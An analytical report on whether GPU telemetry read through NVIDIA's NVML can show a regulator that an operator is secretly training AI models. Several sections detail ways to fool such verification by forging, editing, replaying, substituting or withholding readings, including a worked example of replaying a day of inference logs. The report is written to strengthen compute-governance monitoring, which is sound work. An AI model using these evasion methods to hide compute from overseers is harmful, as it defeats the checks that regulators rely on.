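# The trustworthiness of host-reported GPU telemetry as governance evidence

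## What the counters are asked to prove

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many arithmetic operations in parallel. AI developers use large numbers of them to train and run models. Sensors and counters on each GPU track its power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and the share of time it is busy. Software on the host, the computer that contains the GPU, collects these values, mostly so that engineers can find faults and manage capacity. Researchers in AI governance have proposed that a regulator or a treaty partner could also use the readings to judge whether a GPU is training an AI model.

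That second use treats a maintenance reading as evidence, and the software that gathers it may belong to the party under suspicion. That party is the operator, which owns or runs the GPUs. The verifier must decide from the evidence what the GPUs did. Host-reported telemetry means GPU readings that software on the host collects and passes on.

### The counters

Programs usually get the readings from NVIDIA's chips through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* describes it as an interface for querying a GPU's utilization, memory, temperature, power, clocks and running processes, and as the basis of nvidia-smi, the company's monitoring tool. The library comes with the GPU driver, according to NVIDIA, so it is installed on the host alongside the software that controls the GPU.

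Some of the counters measure less than their names suggest. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* page defines GPU utilization as the percentage of time, over a sample period of between a sixth of a second and one second, in which at least one kernel (a routine running on the GPU) was executing. A small routine that never pauses therefore reads 100%, the same as a job that fills the whole chip. The power counter reports milliwatts, averaged over one second on most designs from the Ampere generation onwards, according to NVIDIA's *Device Queries* reference. No counter exposes a model's weights, training data or code. This is much of the appeal for governance, since an operator could share the readings without revealing trade secrets.

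### From readings to a verdict on training

Proposed rules often treat training differently from inference, which means running a finished model. Executive Order 14110, in force in the United States from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations. Some proposals for an international agreement would restrict large training runs and leave inference unrestricted. To enforce such rules, someone must be able to tell whether a given chip is being used for training or inference.

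Training and inference use hardware differently, which helps distinguish them. Inference needs only a forward pass, in which data flows through the model to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and then an update of the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training takes roughly three times as much as inference for the same amount of text. Training also repeats this cycle of phases, which leaves a pattern in power and memory use.

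In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested how well ordinary NVML readings can reveal that pattern. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and Tajdari at the University of Virginia. They recorded nine counters once a second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between GPU and host. Their data cover 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and include training, inference and unrelated work such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They computed 166 statistics from each window of readings, including averages, variability and periodicity, and used them as inputs to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees.

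On 30-second windows, the classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It caught 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. If a verifier watched 10,000 GPUs that were all doing permitted work, that error rate would produce about 300 false alarms in a single round of windows, so the verifier would have to combine many windows before accusing anyone. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator could move the decision threshold to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed training runs.

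The experiments used single machines with at most eight GPUs, while frontier training runs across many machines, which limits how far the result applies. The more important limit, which Rahman and Tajdari state themselves, is that the result "only holds if the counters themselves are trustworthy". Their evaluation assumes that the operator cannot alter the readings or inject invented ones, and they leave it to hardware protections (a protected path for the readings, a signed channel and verified monitoring software) to ensure this. The 98.2% result therefore shows what honest readings contain, but does not help establish whether a particular operator's readings are honest.

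### Who runs the software

Whether the condition is plausible depends on who monitors whom. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two kinds of evader, each corresponding to a different reporting arrangement.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. A provider would check that a customer's use of rented GPUs fits what the customer declared, and would refer discrepancies to the authorities. Heim, Fist and colleagues judged it likely feasible for providers to recognise large-scale training and inference. Some of the evidence is hard for the customer to alter. Providers already record for billing which hardware a customer used and for how many hours, and those records alone set an upper limit on the computation the customer could have done.

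In modeling this case, Rahman and Tajdari assume that the tenant controls its own programs but not the host operating system, the hardware or the hypervisor (the software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones). The tenant can change what the GPU computes, but the provider's software reads the counters, provided that the driver runs outside the tenant's control. If the driver runs inside a virtual machine that the tenant administers, the tenant controls the NVML readings too.

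In the other arrangement, a GPU owner reports on itself to an outside regulator. The owner may have a reason to change the readings, and it controls the whole software stack they pass through, including the driver, the program that calls NVML and the program that sends the results.

Bare-metal rental looks like the first arrangement but works largely like the second. The provider hands over a physical server without running its own hypervisor on it. Lambda, a GPU cloud company, advertises "direct, unmediated access" to the server's processor, memory, GPU and disk. It keeps control of a separate processor that handles networking and storage, and of a management controller that monitors the hardware's health and directs its start-up. Denvr, another GPU cloud company, acknowledges in *Differences of bare metal and virtual machines* that it has "limited observability into bare metal hosts", and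 makes the tenant responsible for monitoring them and reporting problems. Google Cloud's *Bare Metal Solution overview*, which describes a service not specific to GPUs, likewise leaves the operating system, any hypervisor and the logging to the customer.

| Arrangement | Party under scrutiny | Who runs the software that reads NVML | Who receives the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental with a provider-run host and driver | Tenant | Provider | Provider |
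| Bare-metal rental | Tenant | Tenant | Provider |
| Self-reporting | Owner | Owner | Regulator |

The bare-metal row covers an important case. Lambda names frontier laboratories among the customers who want direct control of the hardware and its firmware, the software that runs on the GPU's own control processors. Lambda sells this product, so it may overstate demand, but if its account is even roughly right, the tenants of most interest to a regulator are also the ones most likely to control their own telemetry. Where a provider does hold the readings, a regulator still has to rely on the provider to report them accurately.

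### Forging and workload disguise

An operator who wants to hide training can change either the computation or the reported telemetry. Workload disguise changes the computation so that the GPU draws power and fills memory as permitted work would, and the counters report this accurately. In forging, the operator leaves the computation alone and submits values that no sensor measured. In replay, the operator submits genuine readings from an earlier time or another job as if they were current.

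Disguise is a contest that a better classifier can win, at least in part. Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds of it, with 20 families of disguise. In one family a feedback controller regulated the load on the GPU, and a classifier trained only on ordinary workloads missed it every time. After they retrained the classifier on the other disguises, but not on this one, it caught 80.4%. Across all the families that did not exploit knowledge of the classifier's internals, detection of an unseen disguise averaged 95.2%, and the average fell to 92.2% with those included. (Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, give 98.2% for this test, but that figure is the accuracy on the corpus as a whole.)

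In the hardest case, the classifier caught only 42.6% of the disguised training. This case used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of weights, and scattered the updates among long stretches of inference. All of the disguises were written in PyTorch, a standard programming framework, and an operator who writes custom GPU routines might evade detection more often.

Disguising training slows it down, because the GPU must spend time on something other than training at full speed. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises on an NVIDIA H200 and found that they reduced training throughput by between 28% and 69%, compared with ordinary training of the whole model.

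Forging has no such price, and a better classifier does nothing against it. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags a fraction *α* of genuine windows of permitted work. A forger records such windows and sends them in while the GPU trains. The classifier receives exactly the input it would have received from an honest operator, so it flags the forger at the same rate:

P(flag | forged report of training) = P(flag | genuine permitted work) = *α*

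With Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, *α* is about 3%. A forger with a copy of the classifier can be caught even less often by sending only windows that pass. Improving the classifier also makes detection worse, since fewer false alarms mean a smaller *α* and so fewer forgeries caught. Gargiulo and Kulp likewise conclude that once the operator can manipulate the readings, "no amount of classifier hardening can detect it". They focus on a current probe outside the GPU, as does Kimpson (2026) in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*.

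Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a host with privileged access can reset, forge or suppress the counters on a GPU, and that even NVIDIA's H100 has no built-in sealed log of its use. They offer this as a premise for their design, not as an experimental result. For self-reporting, though, the premise needs little support, because an owner who writes the program that sends the readings can make it send any numbers without tampering with the GPU.

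### What evidence needs

"Trustworthy" covers several separate properties, and a protection that supplies one may do nothing for another. Six matter for GPU readings:

- Authenticity: the readings come from the source they name, which here means the GPU's own measuring hardware and not a program imitating it.
- Integrity: nobody has altered the readings since that source produced them.
- Freshness: the readings describe the period the verifier asked about. Replay breaks this property even when every value is genuine.
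- Completeness: no stretch of time and no GPU is missing. An operator could report faithfully on 900 chips and leave out the 100 that are training.
- Binding to a particular chip: the readings come from the GPU in question and not from an identical one doing permitted work next to it.
- Accuracy: the values lie close to the physical quantities they stand for.

NVML offers something that resembles binding, since a program can use it to request a board's serial number, which NVIDIA describes as globally unique and as matching the tag on the board. But the serial number reaches the verifier through the same host software as the power readings, and software that can fake those readings can also report a serial number copied from another board.

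Accuracy is a concern even when nobody is cheating. NVIDIA's reference gives an error margin for the power reading, plus or minus 5%, only for the old Fermi and Kepler generations. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) checked the onboard sensors against an external meter because they thought the sensors were poorly understood. Rahman and Tajdari similarly checked one desktop machine using a smart plug at the wall. Over 13 undisguised workloads, each additional watt in the NVML reading corresponded to 0.97 additional watts at the wall. This supports the sensor's accuracy on a machine its owners had no reason to tamper with, but it isn't evidence for the other five properties, which concern what happens to a value after the sensor produces it.

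Cryptography supplies standard tools for several of the six. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing a single digit of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct two sets of data that share one. A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The signer uses a secret private key to compute a signature from the hash of a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed that message and that it has not changed since. To detect the reuse of an old signed message, the verifier first sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it has never used before, and the signer must include it in what it signs. This shows that the message was signed after the verifier chose the nonce.

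A valid signature shows which key signed the data, but not how the signer obtained it. Suppose a program on the operator's host holds the private key. If a GPU draws 600 watts during training, the program can record 150 watts instead and sign that figure together with the verifier's nonce. Every check the verifier can make on the signature will succeed.

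## How a reading gets from the sensor to the verifier

The program that signs the false 150-watt reading comes late in the read path, the chain of hardware and software between the sensor and the verifier. A power reading passes through a resistor, several control processors, NVIDIA's firmware, a driver and a library before any program on the host receives it. At most of these stages, a different person or company could change the reading.

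### From the board to the driver

A power reading starts as a small voltage. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour took several graphics cards apart and found shunt resistors on cards from the Kepler generation onwards. A shunt is a resistor of very low resistance in the supply line, and the voltage across it is proportional to the current through it. The shunts on an RTX 2060 Super are 5 milliohms, so a current of 10 amperes produces 50 millivolts. A monitoring chip on the back of the card, beside a small microcontroller, measures that voltage. At a supply voltage of 12 volts, 10 amperes means 120 watts on that line, and the card's total power is the sum over its supply lines. Some older and cheaper cards have no shunt and only estimate power from how active the parts of the chip are.

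The values then go to control processors on the GPU. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these on the H100, the GPU System Processor (GSP), which takes over much of the GPU's start-up and resource management from the driver. Firmware turns the raw sensor values into the figure that software can request, probably averaging them over some period. NVIDIA publishes little about this process, so Yang, Adámek and Armour had to infer the averaging periods by running loads with a known pattern and comparing the pattern with the readings.

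NVIDIA signs the firmware, and the GPU checks the signature before running it, so an operator cannot simply install its own version. But the signature doesn't cover the numbers that the firmware produces.

The kernel driver, the part of the operating system that controls the GPU, is the only host software that communicates with the GSP. NVIDIA publishes the source code for its kernel driver modules but not for its GPU firmware. Gu and colleagues used the published source to add their own code to the kernel module and study how it communicates with the GPU. An owner could edit the same module so that it changes a power value before passing it on. An auditor can read the published source to check what NVIDIA's driver is meant to do, but can't tell from it which version a particular host is running.

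### From the driver to the verifier

NVML gets the reading from the driver and passes it to the program that requested it. According to NVIDIA's reference, a program that requests the power draw of a GPU drawing 300 watts receives only a status code and the number 300,000, in milliwatts. The reply has no signature, no timestamp and nothing that ties it to a particular chip. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) notes that the figure covers the whole board, including memory. NVML can also fetch a signed attestation report, but that report covers the GPU's identity, firmware and security settings, not its power draw.

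A collecting agent is a program that calls NVML at regular intervals and stores the results. One example is WattAMeter, an open-source package that *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) uses to record power on clusters. It samples the power of processors and GPUs, writes the series to disk, and can add a machine ID and a job number to each record. A verifier needs the ID and job number to interpret the readings, but both come from the host, not the GPU.

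The agent or another program then sends the log over a network. Encryption can stop outsiders from changing the records on the way, but it doesn't protect against changes the operator made before sending them.

The table sets out these stages for an owner that reports on its own GPUs.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves | Who can change it | Signature today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor on the board | Electric current | Digital values for current and voltage | Anyone with physical access to the board | None |
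| Control processors and firmware | Sensor values | Averaged power | NVIDIA, by issuing new firmware | On the firmware, not on the reading |
| Kernel driver | Reply from the firmware | Value for NVML | Owner | None on the reading |
| NVML | Value from the driver | Whole number of milliwatts | Owner, by replacing the library | None on the reading |
| Collecting agent | Number from NVML | Record with a time and a machine ID | Owner | None, unless the owner adds one |
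| Log | Records | Stored file or database | Owner | None, unless the owner adds one |
| Network | Stored records | Delivered records | Owner, before sending | Encryption may protect the transfer |
| Verifier | Delivered records | A verdict on the workload | Verifier | Can check only signatures that earlier stages added |

The firmware is the only stage before the verifier that the owner can't readily change, but it doesn't sign the reading. The owner can therefore change the number at any later stage they control without leaving a trace in the record. If a cloud provider runs the host and the driver, the provider takes the owner's place in the table.

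### The path through the management controller

Most servers have a second route to the GPU's readings through a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the mainboard with its own firmware and usually its own network connection. Administrators use it to monitor the hardware and to restart a server whose operating system has failed. Readings that go through the BMC are called out-of-band because they bypass the host's operating system, kernel driver, NVML and collecting agent.

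In a self-reporting arrangement, the BMC's readings are not independent evidence, because the host's owner also owns the BMC and runs the program that collects its output. Gu and colleagues include the BMC among the tools of an attacker who controls the host, since it can change a GPU's settings as well as query them. A verifier who compared the BMC's readings with the host's would catch an owner who had altered only one set, but an owner who controls both can make them agree.

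The BMC is more useful when a different party controls it, as on Lambda's bare-metal servers. The provider could then collect power readings that never pass through the tenant's software, as long as the tenant cannot access the controller from the host. But both routes begin on the same GPU board, so if the sensor is wrong, both sets of readings will probably be wrong in the same way.

### Measurements and computed summaries

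Rahman and Tajdari loosely describe their nine signals as purely physical or electrical measurements. Power and temperature come from sensors, and someone with a meter or a thermometer could check them. But memory used is a count of bytes, and the two utilization figures are percentages that the GPU's software computes from its own record of activity. An outside instrument can show that a GPU is drawing power, but it cannot directly confirm a utilization of 87%.

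Memory utilization, like GPU utilization, measures time. NVIDIA defines it as the share of the sample period in which the GPU was reading or writing its memory, so a GPU whose memory is full can report 0% if nothing accesses that memory.

Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, measured how far GPU utilization can diverge from the work a chip does. They ran almost 3,000 training jobs on six GPU models and compared utilization with model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of a chip's peak arithmetic capacity that goes into the model's own calculations:

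MFU = (tokens processed per second × operations needed per token) / peak operations per second

On AMD's MI210, GPU utilization read 100% at every batch size (the number of text samples the GPU processes together) from 1 to 128. Over that range, model FLOPs utilization (MFU) rose from 1.2% to 44.3% and power from 72 to 148 watts. NVIDIA's utilization counter was more informative. It started at 40–55% at a batch size of 1 and levelled off near 90%, well before MFU stopped rising.

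Since its Hopper generation, NVIDIA has offered better summaries through a set of NVML functions called GPM, which use continuously running counters and so do not miss short bursts of activity. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports on four weeks of ordinary use on 208 H100s at RWTH Aachen University. The GPU utilization shown by nvidia-smi had a correlation of 0.79 with power draw, compared with 0.86 for GPM's version and 0.95 for a GPM metric that counts how many of the chip's processing units are active.

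Some of these summaries need interpretation because they depend on the chip's clock speed, which changes during a job. Wassermann and colleagues checked two clock-dependent metrics against NVIDIA's detailed profiler and found that the uncorrected values were off by 28.35 and 8.74 percentage points on average. Correcting for clock speed reduced the errors to 2.31 and 0.95 points. NVML releases only the percentages it computes from the raw counter values, so a verifier could not redo the calculation even with the operator's full cooperation.

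### How accurate honest power readings are

The most extensive test of the power sensor is still the one in *Part-time Power Measurements*, which covered more than 70 GPUs of over 25 models. For about 20 cards they had physical access to, Yang, Adámek and Armour placed a meter between the power supply and the card and recorded its readings 5,000 times a second. Under a steady load, the onboard readings rose almost perfectly linearly with the metered power, but the slope differed from card to card. In most cases the error was within 5% of the true power. NVIDIA claimed in its nvidia-smi documentation at the time that the error was at most 5 watts, but a 5% error on a GPU drawing 700 watts is 35 watts.

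The error showed no pattern by model or manufacturer, and probably comes from small differences between individual shunt resistors. Because each card's error is stable, someone who measured a card once against a good meter could correct its later readings almost completely. Without that calibration, a verifier can trust comparisons between two readings from one GPU more than comparisons between readings from two GPUs.

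Timing causes larger errors. Each reading is an average over a short window, and on some GPUs there are gaps between the windows. The A100 produces a new reading every 100 milliseconds but averages over only 25 milliseconds, so its readings leave out 75% of the time. The H100 has the same gaps when a program requests instantaneous power, although its default reading is a one-second average.

Suppose an A100 alternates between 400 watts for 25 milliseconds and 100 watts for 75 milliseconds, so its true average is 175 watts. Every reading will be 400 watts if the sensor's window lines up with the busy part, or 100 watts if it falls in the quiet part. Yang, Adámek and Armour saw this kind of error on a real A100, where nvidia-smi reported anything from 80 to 200 watts for repeated runs of the same routine.

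In tests on nine real workloads, running each workload once and relying on nvidia-smi gave an average error of 39% in measured energy use. Repeating the workload, inserting short delays so that the measurement windows fell on different parts of it, and discarding the readings from the start cut the error to about 5%. A verifier usually cannot use this method, because it requires asking an operator to rerun a job with pauses in it.

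These gaps matter less for telling training from inference than for measuring energy. Rahman and Tajdari polled once a second, so on an A100 their power readings covered about 2.5% of the time. Their classifier still reached 100% accuracy on undisguised workloads on both versions of the A100, even when they trained it only on data from the other GPU models. It also used eight other counters and needed only a recognisable pattern, so errors that would spoil an energy measurement may have little effect on it. The result doesn't show how much the gaps would help an operator who timed activity to fall between the measurement windows.

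The time span and hardware that a power reading covers can also change with the driver and the GPU model. For Ampere cards other than the A100, *Part-time Power Measurements* reports that the reading is a one-second average in drivers released before March 2023, a 100-millisecond average in version 530, and a one-second average again in later versions. On the GH200, which combines a GPU and a conventional processor in one package, the "instant" GPU power reading also included the processor's power. A verifier therefore needs to know the exact hardware and driver version to interpret even an unaltered log, and the host reports the driver version.

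Later tests mostly support the sensor's accuracy, but they also show that its reported values depend heavily on how software reads it. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, connected a calibrated laboratory meter to a server with four H100s and trained 500 small neural networks on one of the GPUs. Energy figures from nvidia-smi had a correlation of 0.99 with the meter over complete training runs, but only 0.64 over single epochs (one pass through the training data, which took around 12 seconds).

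The fault was in the collecting agent, not the sensor. The agent was supposed to record ten samples a second, but in 39% of epochs it recorded ten or fewer in total, and those epochs appeared to use little power. When Kocher and colleagues called NVML directly in a follow-up with 20 networks, the correlation for single epochs was 0.99. This is awkward for a verifier because an innocent fault made a working GPU look less busy than it was.

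Readings that correlate highly with the true power could still all be 10% too low. An external meter on a whole server also measures the power of components other than the GPU, so estimating the GPU's power means subtracting theirs. On this server, the power left after subtracting the reported draw of the processors, memory and GPUs was 783 watts at idle and 941 watts under a heavy processor load. Enskat and Wiesner also compared onboard readings with a whole-machine meter, for an L40 and a Quadro RTX 5000. They found a linear relationship that explained more than 99% of the variation, with a constant offset for the rest of the computer.

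NVML's readings are too coarse to capture short events. *PowerSensor3* (2025) presents an open-source power meter and compares its readings with NVML's on an RTX 4000 Ada. NVML's instantaneous reading agreed reasonably well with the meter overall but missed the brief dips between phases of a computation, and its averaged reading was useless for measuring a single routine. On an AMD W7700, the built-in readings closely matched the meter.

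NVML partly solves this with a separate counter that adds up all the energy a GPU has used. Dividing the counter's increase by the elapsed time gives the average power for the whole interval. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) relies on the counter for this reason, and uses the one-second power average only as a rough diagnostic. The counter would also have one advantage for a verifier, because if an agent skips a minute of readings, the next value still includes the energy from that minute. Rahman and Tajdari's nine signals did not include the counter.

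### The smart-plug check

Rahman and Tajdari used a smart plug to check a desktop computer with an RTX 5080. The plug recorded the whole machine's power once a second while they ran 49 workloads: an idle baseline, 12 ordinary workloads and 36 runs of disguised training. This gave 13,571 pairs of readings, with the two readings in each pair typically 78 milliseconds apart.

For the idle baseline and the ordinary workloads, the best-fitting line was:

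wall power = 0.97 × NVML power + 76.1 watts

The 76.1 watts are the power drawn by the rest of the computer. The slope reasonably supports the sensor's accuracy, but the test is coarse. Individual readings were typically 38 watts off the line, so the test could not have revealed an error of a few percent. A desktop power supply loses some energy as heat, so a perfect GPU reading should give a slope a little above 1. Either NVML slightly overstated the increases in power, or the rest of the machine drew less when the GPU drew more.

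Across all 49 workloads, the slope rose to 1.50 and the typical error to 62 watts. These increases came from four families of disguise that made heavy use of the computer's main processor, not from a less accurate GPU sensor. NVML does not measure the main processor, so the extra power appeared only in measurements at the plug. During those runs, the machine drew 180–230 watts more than NVML reported for the GPU, compared with 68–80 watts more for ordinary AI and scientific workloads.

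## Forged, replayed and withheld readings

The smart plug could expose some disguises because they drew extra power. An operator who controls the host can more simply leave the training unchanged and send a false report about it.

### Five kinds of false report

The table sorts false reports by what is wrong with them. The third column lists the stages of the read path where an operator can introduce the falsehood, so the verifier would have to trust those stages.

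| Kind | What the verifier receives | Stages it exploits | Property it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented values | Numbers that no sensor produced | Driver, NVML or collecting agent | Authenticity |
| Edited values | Real readings with some numbers changed | Any stage from the driver to the log | Integrity |
| Replay | Real readings from an earlier period | Agent or log, where the host attaches the time | Freshness |
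| Substitution | Real, current readings from another GPU | Driver, NVML or agent, which supply the chip's identity | Binding to a particular chip |
| Omission | Real readings with periods or chips missing | Agent, log or network, and the operator's own list of its GPUs | Completeness |

Invented values work because the verifier assumes that any output presented as NVML's comes from a real GPU. An operator who edits values starts from a real measurement and changes only what would reveal the training.

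An operator could substitute readings from one GPU for those of another. Suppose it has 1,000 GPUs, half training and half running inference. It could submit the inference half's readings twice, once under each half's serial numbers. Those readings are current, so a verifier who checked only their freshness would accept them.

An operator can hide work by withholding readings, without falsifying any. Readings also go missing by accident, as they did when the collecting agent in Kocher and colleagues' experiment fell behind, so any workable rule has to tolerate some gaps. If a rule allowed 2% of readings to be missing at a site with 10,000 GPUs, the operator could hide as much work as 200 GPUs do running all the time. The energy counter can show that a chip was busy during a gap, as long as the operator hasn't edited or reset the counter. If whole chips are missing, the remaining readings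 won't show that, so the verifier needs an outside record of how many GPUs the operator has.

The categories can overlap. A replayed record usually needs a new date, so strictly speaking it also contains an edit. The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind may do nothing for another. If the GPU signed each power reading, the verifier could detect an edited value, but an old reading would still carry a valid signature. (An operator with physical access could also make the sensor itself measure wrongly, which breaks accuracy.)

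The classifier's verdict can be false even when the readings are genuine. A regulator might let the classifier run on the operator's own machines so that the readings never leave the site. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the operator could then replace the classifier with a version that labels everything as inference, so they want hardware to protect the classifier as well as the readings.

An evader's choice among these options depends on which parts of the machine it controls. Monfared and colleagues describe four settings: one in which neither the host nor the GPU is trustworthy, two in which only the host is trustworthy, and one in which both take part in a secure channel that the vendor supports. A trustworthy host would rule out false reports by the driver, NVML and the agent, though a modified GPU could still send it invented values. The four settings do not include the opposite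 case, in which only the GPU is trustworthy. A self-reporting owner is closer to that case, because its host is untrustworthy but its GPU may run genuine firmware.

### Simulated GPUs

Engineers routinely produce GPU readings without a GPU to test software. Testing a scheduling program or a monitoring dashboard on a real cluster of H100s is expensive, so they simulate the cluster.

NVIDIA's *Fake GPU Operator (Development / Testing)* describes a package for Kubernetes, a widely used system for distributing programs across a cluster. (A Kubernetes "operator" is a management program, not the operator who owns the GPUs.) The package lets an engineer make machines with no GPUs advertise any number of them. In NVIDIA's example, each machine advertises eight H100s. NVIDIA's own deployment software then finds these GPUs and manages work on them as though they were real. NVIDIA says the package is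 for development and load testing only, not for production use.

The simulated values can be crude. A set of installation notes from September 2025, also called *Fake GPU Operator*, reproduces the nvidia-smi output for a simulated H100. The GPU appears to be 100% busy with its memory full, although the program supposedly keeping it busy was only waiting. Despite the apparent load, it draws only 11 watts at 33 °C, and its power limit is 70 watts, a tenth of the limit on the largest H100 models.

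Other tools imitate other stages of the read path. At the library stage, the Go package index pkg.go.dev lists a mock NVML device that programs can query in place of a real one. HAMi's *Lab 5*, a tutorial from an open-source project for sharing GPUs between jobs, uses NVIDIA's nvml-mock library to make a machine report eight A100s that it doesn't have. A source file under NVIDIA's copyright defines a "mock device for testing GPU telemetry" that can return a fixed response or simulate errors.

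NVIDIA's *Error Injection* describes a test function in the Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), the company's monitoring tool for data centers. An engineer can use it to insert a value at the collecting-agent stage, and DCGM then reports that value as if it came from the GPU. In one example, a program watching for faults receives an alert about memory errors that never happened. *NVIDIA DCGM simulation*, labmonkeys-space's design for an open-source simulator, adds values that change over time, with profiles for servers containing eight A100s, H100s or H200s.

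These tools have legitimate purposes, and an attentive verifier would detect the simplest of them. They show that software written for real GPUs will accept readings that no GPU produced. Inventing a series of readings that a trained classifier would label as inference is harder than getting a dashboard to display fake readings, and the tools don't show how hard it would be.

### The io.net case

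People have also faked GPUs for money. io.net rents out computing power from many separate GPU suppliers, whom it rewards with a cryptocurrency. On 28 April 2024, according to CryptoRank, its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, published an account of an attack on the network. He said about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* (2024). Shadid called it a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many, and said the attackers wanted the rewards meant for suppliers.

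The company's count of its real GPUs fell sharply as it investigated. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* (2024) reports that the network had recently listed more than half a million nodes. io.net's tests verified 120,000 of them, but the company then found that attackers had gamed this number too. Shadid finally put the number of real, active GPUs at around 12,000. If that is right, only about a tenth of the devices that had passed the tests remained in the count.

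All of these figures come from io.net, which had a reason to blame outsiders. Critics, most prominently the former drug-company executive Martin Shkreli, had been asking how many GPUs the network really had, and io.net was about to launch its own token. Company executives suggested that Shkreli had motives of his own. Protos noted that others had also found the numbers hard to verify independently.

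The attackers in this case faked devices rather than workload counters. They also overstated how much hardware they had, whereas an operator hiding training would want to understate its hardware or misreport what the hardware was doing. The case is therefore weak evidence about how often operators would forge counters, but it suggests that some people will fake GPUs on a large scale if they are paid according to poorly checked reports.

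io.net now tests devices directly. According to the company's *Proof of Work* page, each device must solve a computing puzzle every hour, and the system checks that it has as much memory as its supplier claims. The test normally occupies a device for no more than 15 minutes. Passing it is evidence that working hardware was available at that time, but says little about what the hardware did for the rest of the hour.

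### Checking whether the readings agree

A verifier who can't trust any single reading can still check whether the readings are consistent with each other. Power and energy offer the most direct comparison, since the increase in the energy counter should equal the average power multiplied by the elapsed time:

E<sub>end</sub> − E<sub>start</sub> ≈ average power × elapsed time

Suppose a GPU draws 600 watts for an hour and the operator edits the power readings to 150 watts but forgets to edit the energy counter. The edited readings imply 150 watt-hours, but the counter has risen by 600 watt-hours.

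Temperature provides another check. Under a steady load, a chip settles at a temperature that depends on the cooling air and the power it draws:

chip temperature ≈ air temperature + *R* × power

Here *R* describes how well the cooling system removes heat. If, for example, *R* is 0.08 °C per watt and the air is at 25 °C, a GPU drawing 600 watts will reach about 73 °C, and one drawing 150 watts about 37 °C. A report of 150 watts at 73 °C would imply that the air was at 61 °C or that the cooling had failed. Temperature also lags behind power, so a forger who invented the two series separately would probably get the timing wrong. Clock speeds provide another check, because a GPU can't draw close to its maximum power at its lowest clock speed.

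The simulated H100 in the installation notes would fail these checks because no real H100 runs at full utilization on 11 watts. However, Enskat and Wiesner found that utilization and power can be only loosely related even when the readings are genuine, so a verifier would have to accept a wide range of combinations.

The energy check needs a generous tolerance as well. A power log sampled once a second can miss changes between samples, and gaps in some sensors' measurement windows add more error. A strict threshold would wrongly flag honest operators with imperfect monitoring, though loosening it would make careful edits to the log harder to detect.

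Even a strict energy check can miss some edits, because it compares only totals. Moving some of the reported power from one second to the next would leave the total energy unchanged, but it could alter how the readings change over time, which is mainly how Rahman and Tajdari separate training from inference. The second stage of their two-stage classifier uses features such as periodicity rather than absolute levels of power and memory. They did not test edited readings, so it isn't known how well such an edit would fool their classifier.

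They did add features based on cumulative energy and on the correlation between power and memory, but these were meant to catch disguised workloads. Their software calculates the features from the readings it receives, so if the operator has falsified those readings consistently, the features will be consistent too.

Consistency checks are worth making because they take little effort and catch careless forgeries and many accidental faults. They are weak because every value passes through the same host. An operator with real GPUs can also record readings that agree and replay them, without having to simulate the physics.

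### Replaying a day of inference

Suppose a GPU serves customers on Monday and trains a model on Tuesday. Once a second on Monday, the collecting agent records the nine counters and the energy used, producing 86,400 records. The GPU averages 350 watts on Monday, using 8.4 kilowatt-hours, and 650 watts on Tuesday, using 15.6 kilowatt-hours. The operator submits Monday's records with Tuesday's date on them.

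The verifier finds nothing wrong. The power readings add up to the reported 8.4 kilowatt-hours, and the temperature rises and falls shortly after the power does. The clock speeds and memory use fit the load because a real GPU under that load produced them. The classifier divides the day into 2,880 windows of 30 seconds. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rate of 3.06%, it flags about 88 windows as training. It would have flagged the same 88 on Monday, when there was no training. The record omits the other 7.2 kilowatt-hours that the GPU used on Tuesday.

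A verifier could ask for the energy counter's running total instead of the energy used in each second. If the operator then submitted Monday's record again for Tuesday, it would start from Monday's opening value, which is 8.4 kilowatt-hours too low. But no signature protects the total, so the operator could add 8.4 kilowatt-hours to every reading without changing the differences between them.

The verifier could also keep old submissions and check new ones against them. Genuine readings from two different days would almost never match second by second, so an exact match would be strong evidence of replay. This works only if the operator has already submitted the original. Readings recorded before reporting began, or on a GPU outside the scheme, would have no earlier copy to match.

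Outside events may occasionally expose a false record. If the site lost power on Tuesday afternoon, a record showing uninterrupted inference that afternoon must be false. A verifier can't count on such events, so the general remedy is to require each record to include a nonce and a sequence number, both covered by a signature that the host cannot produce.

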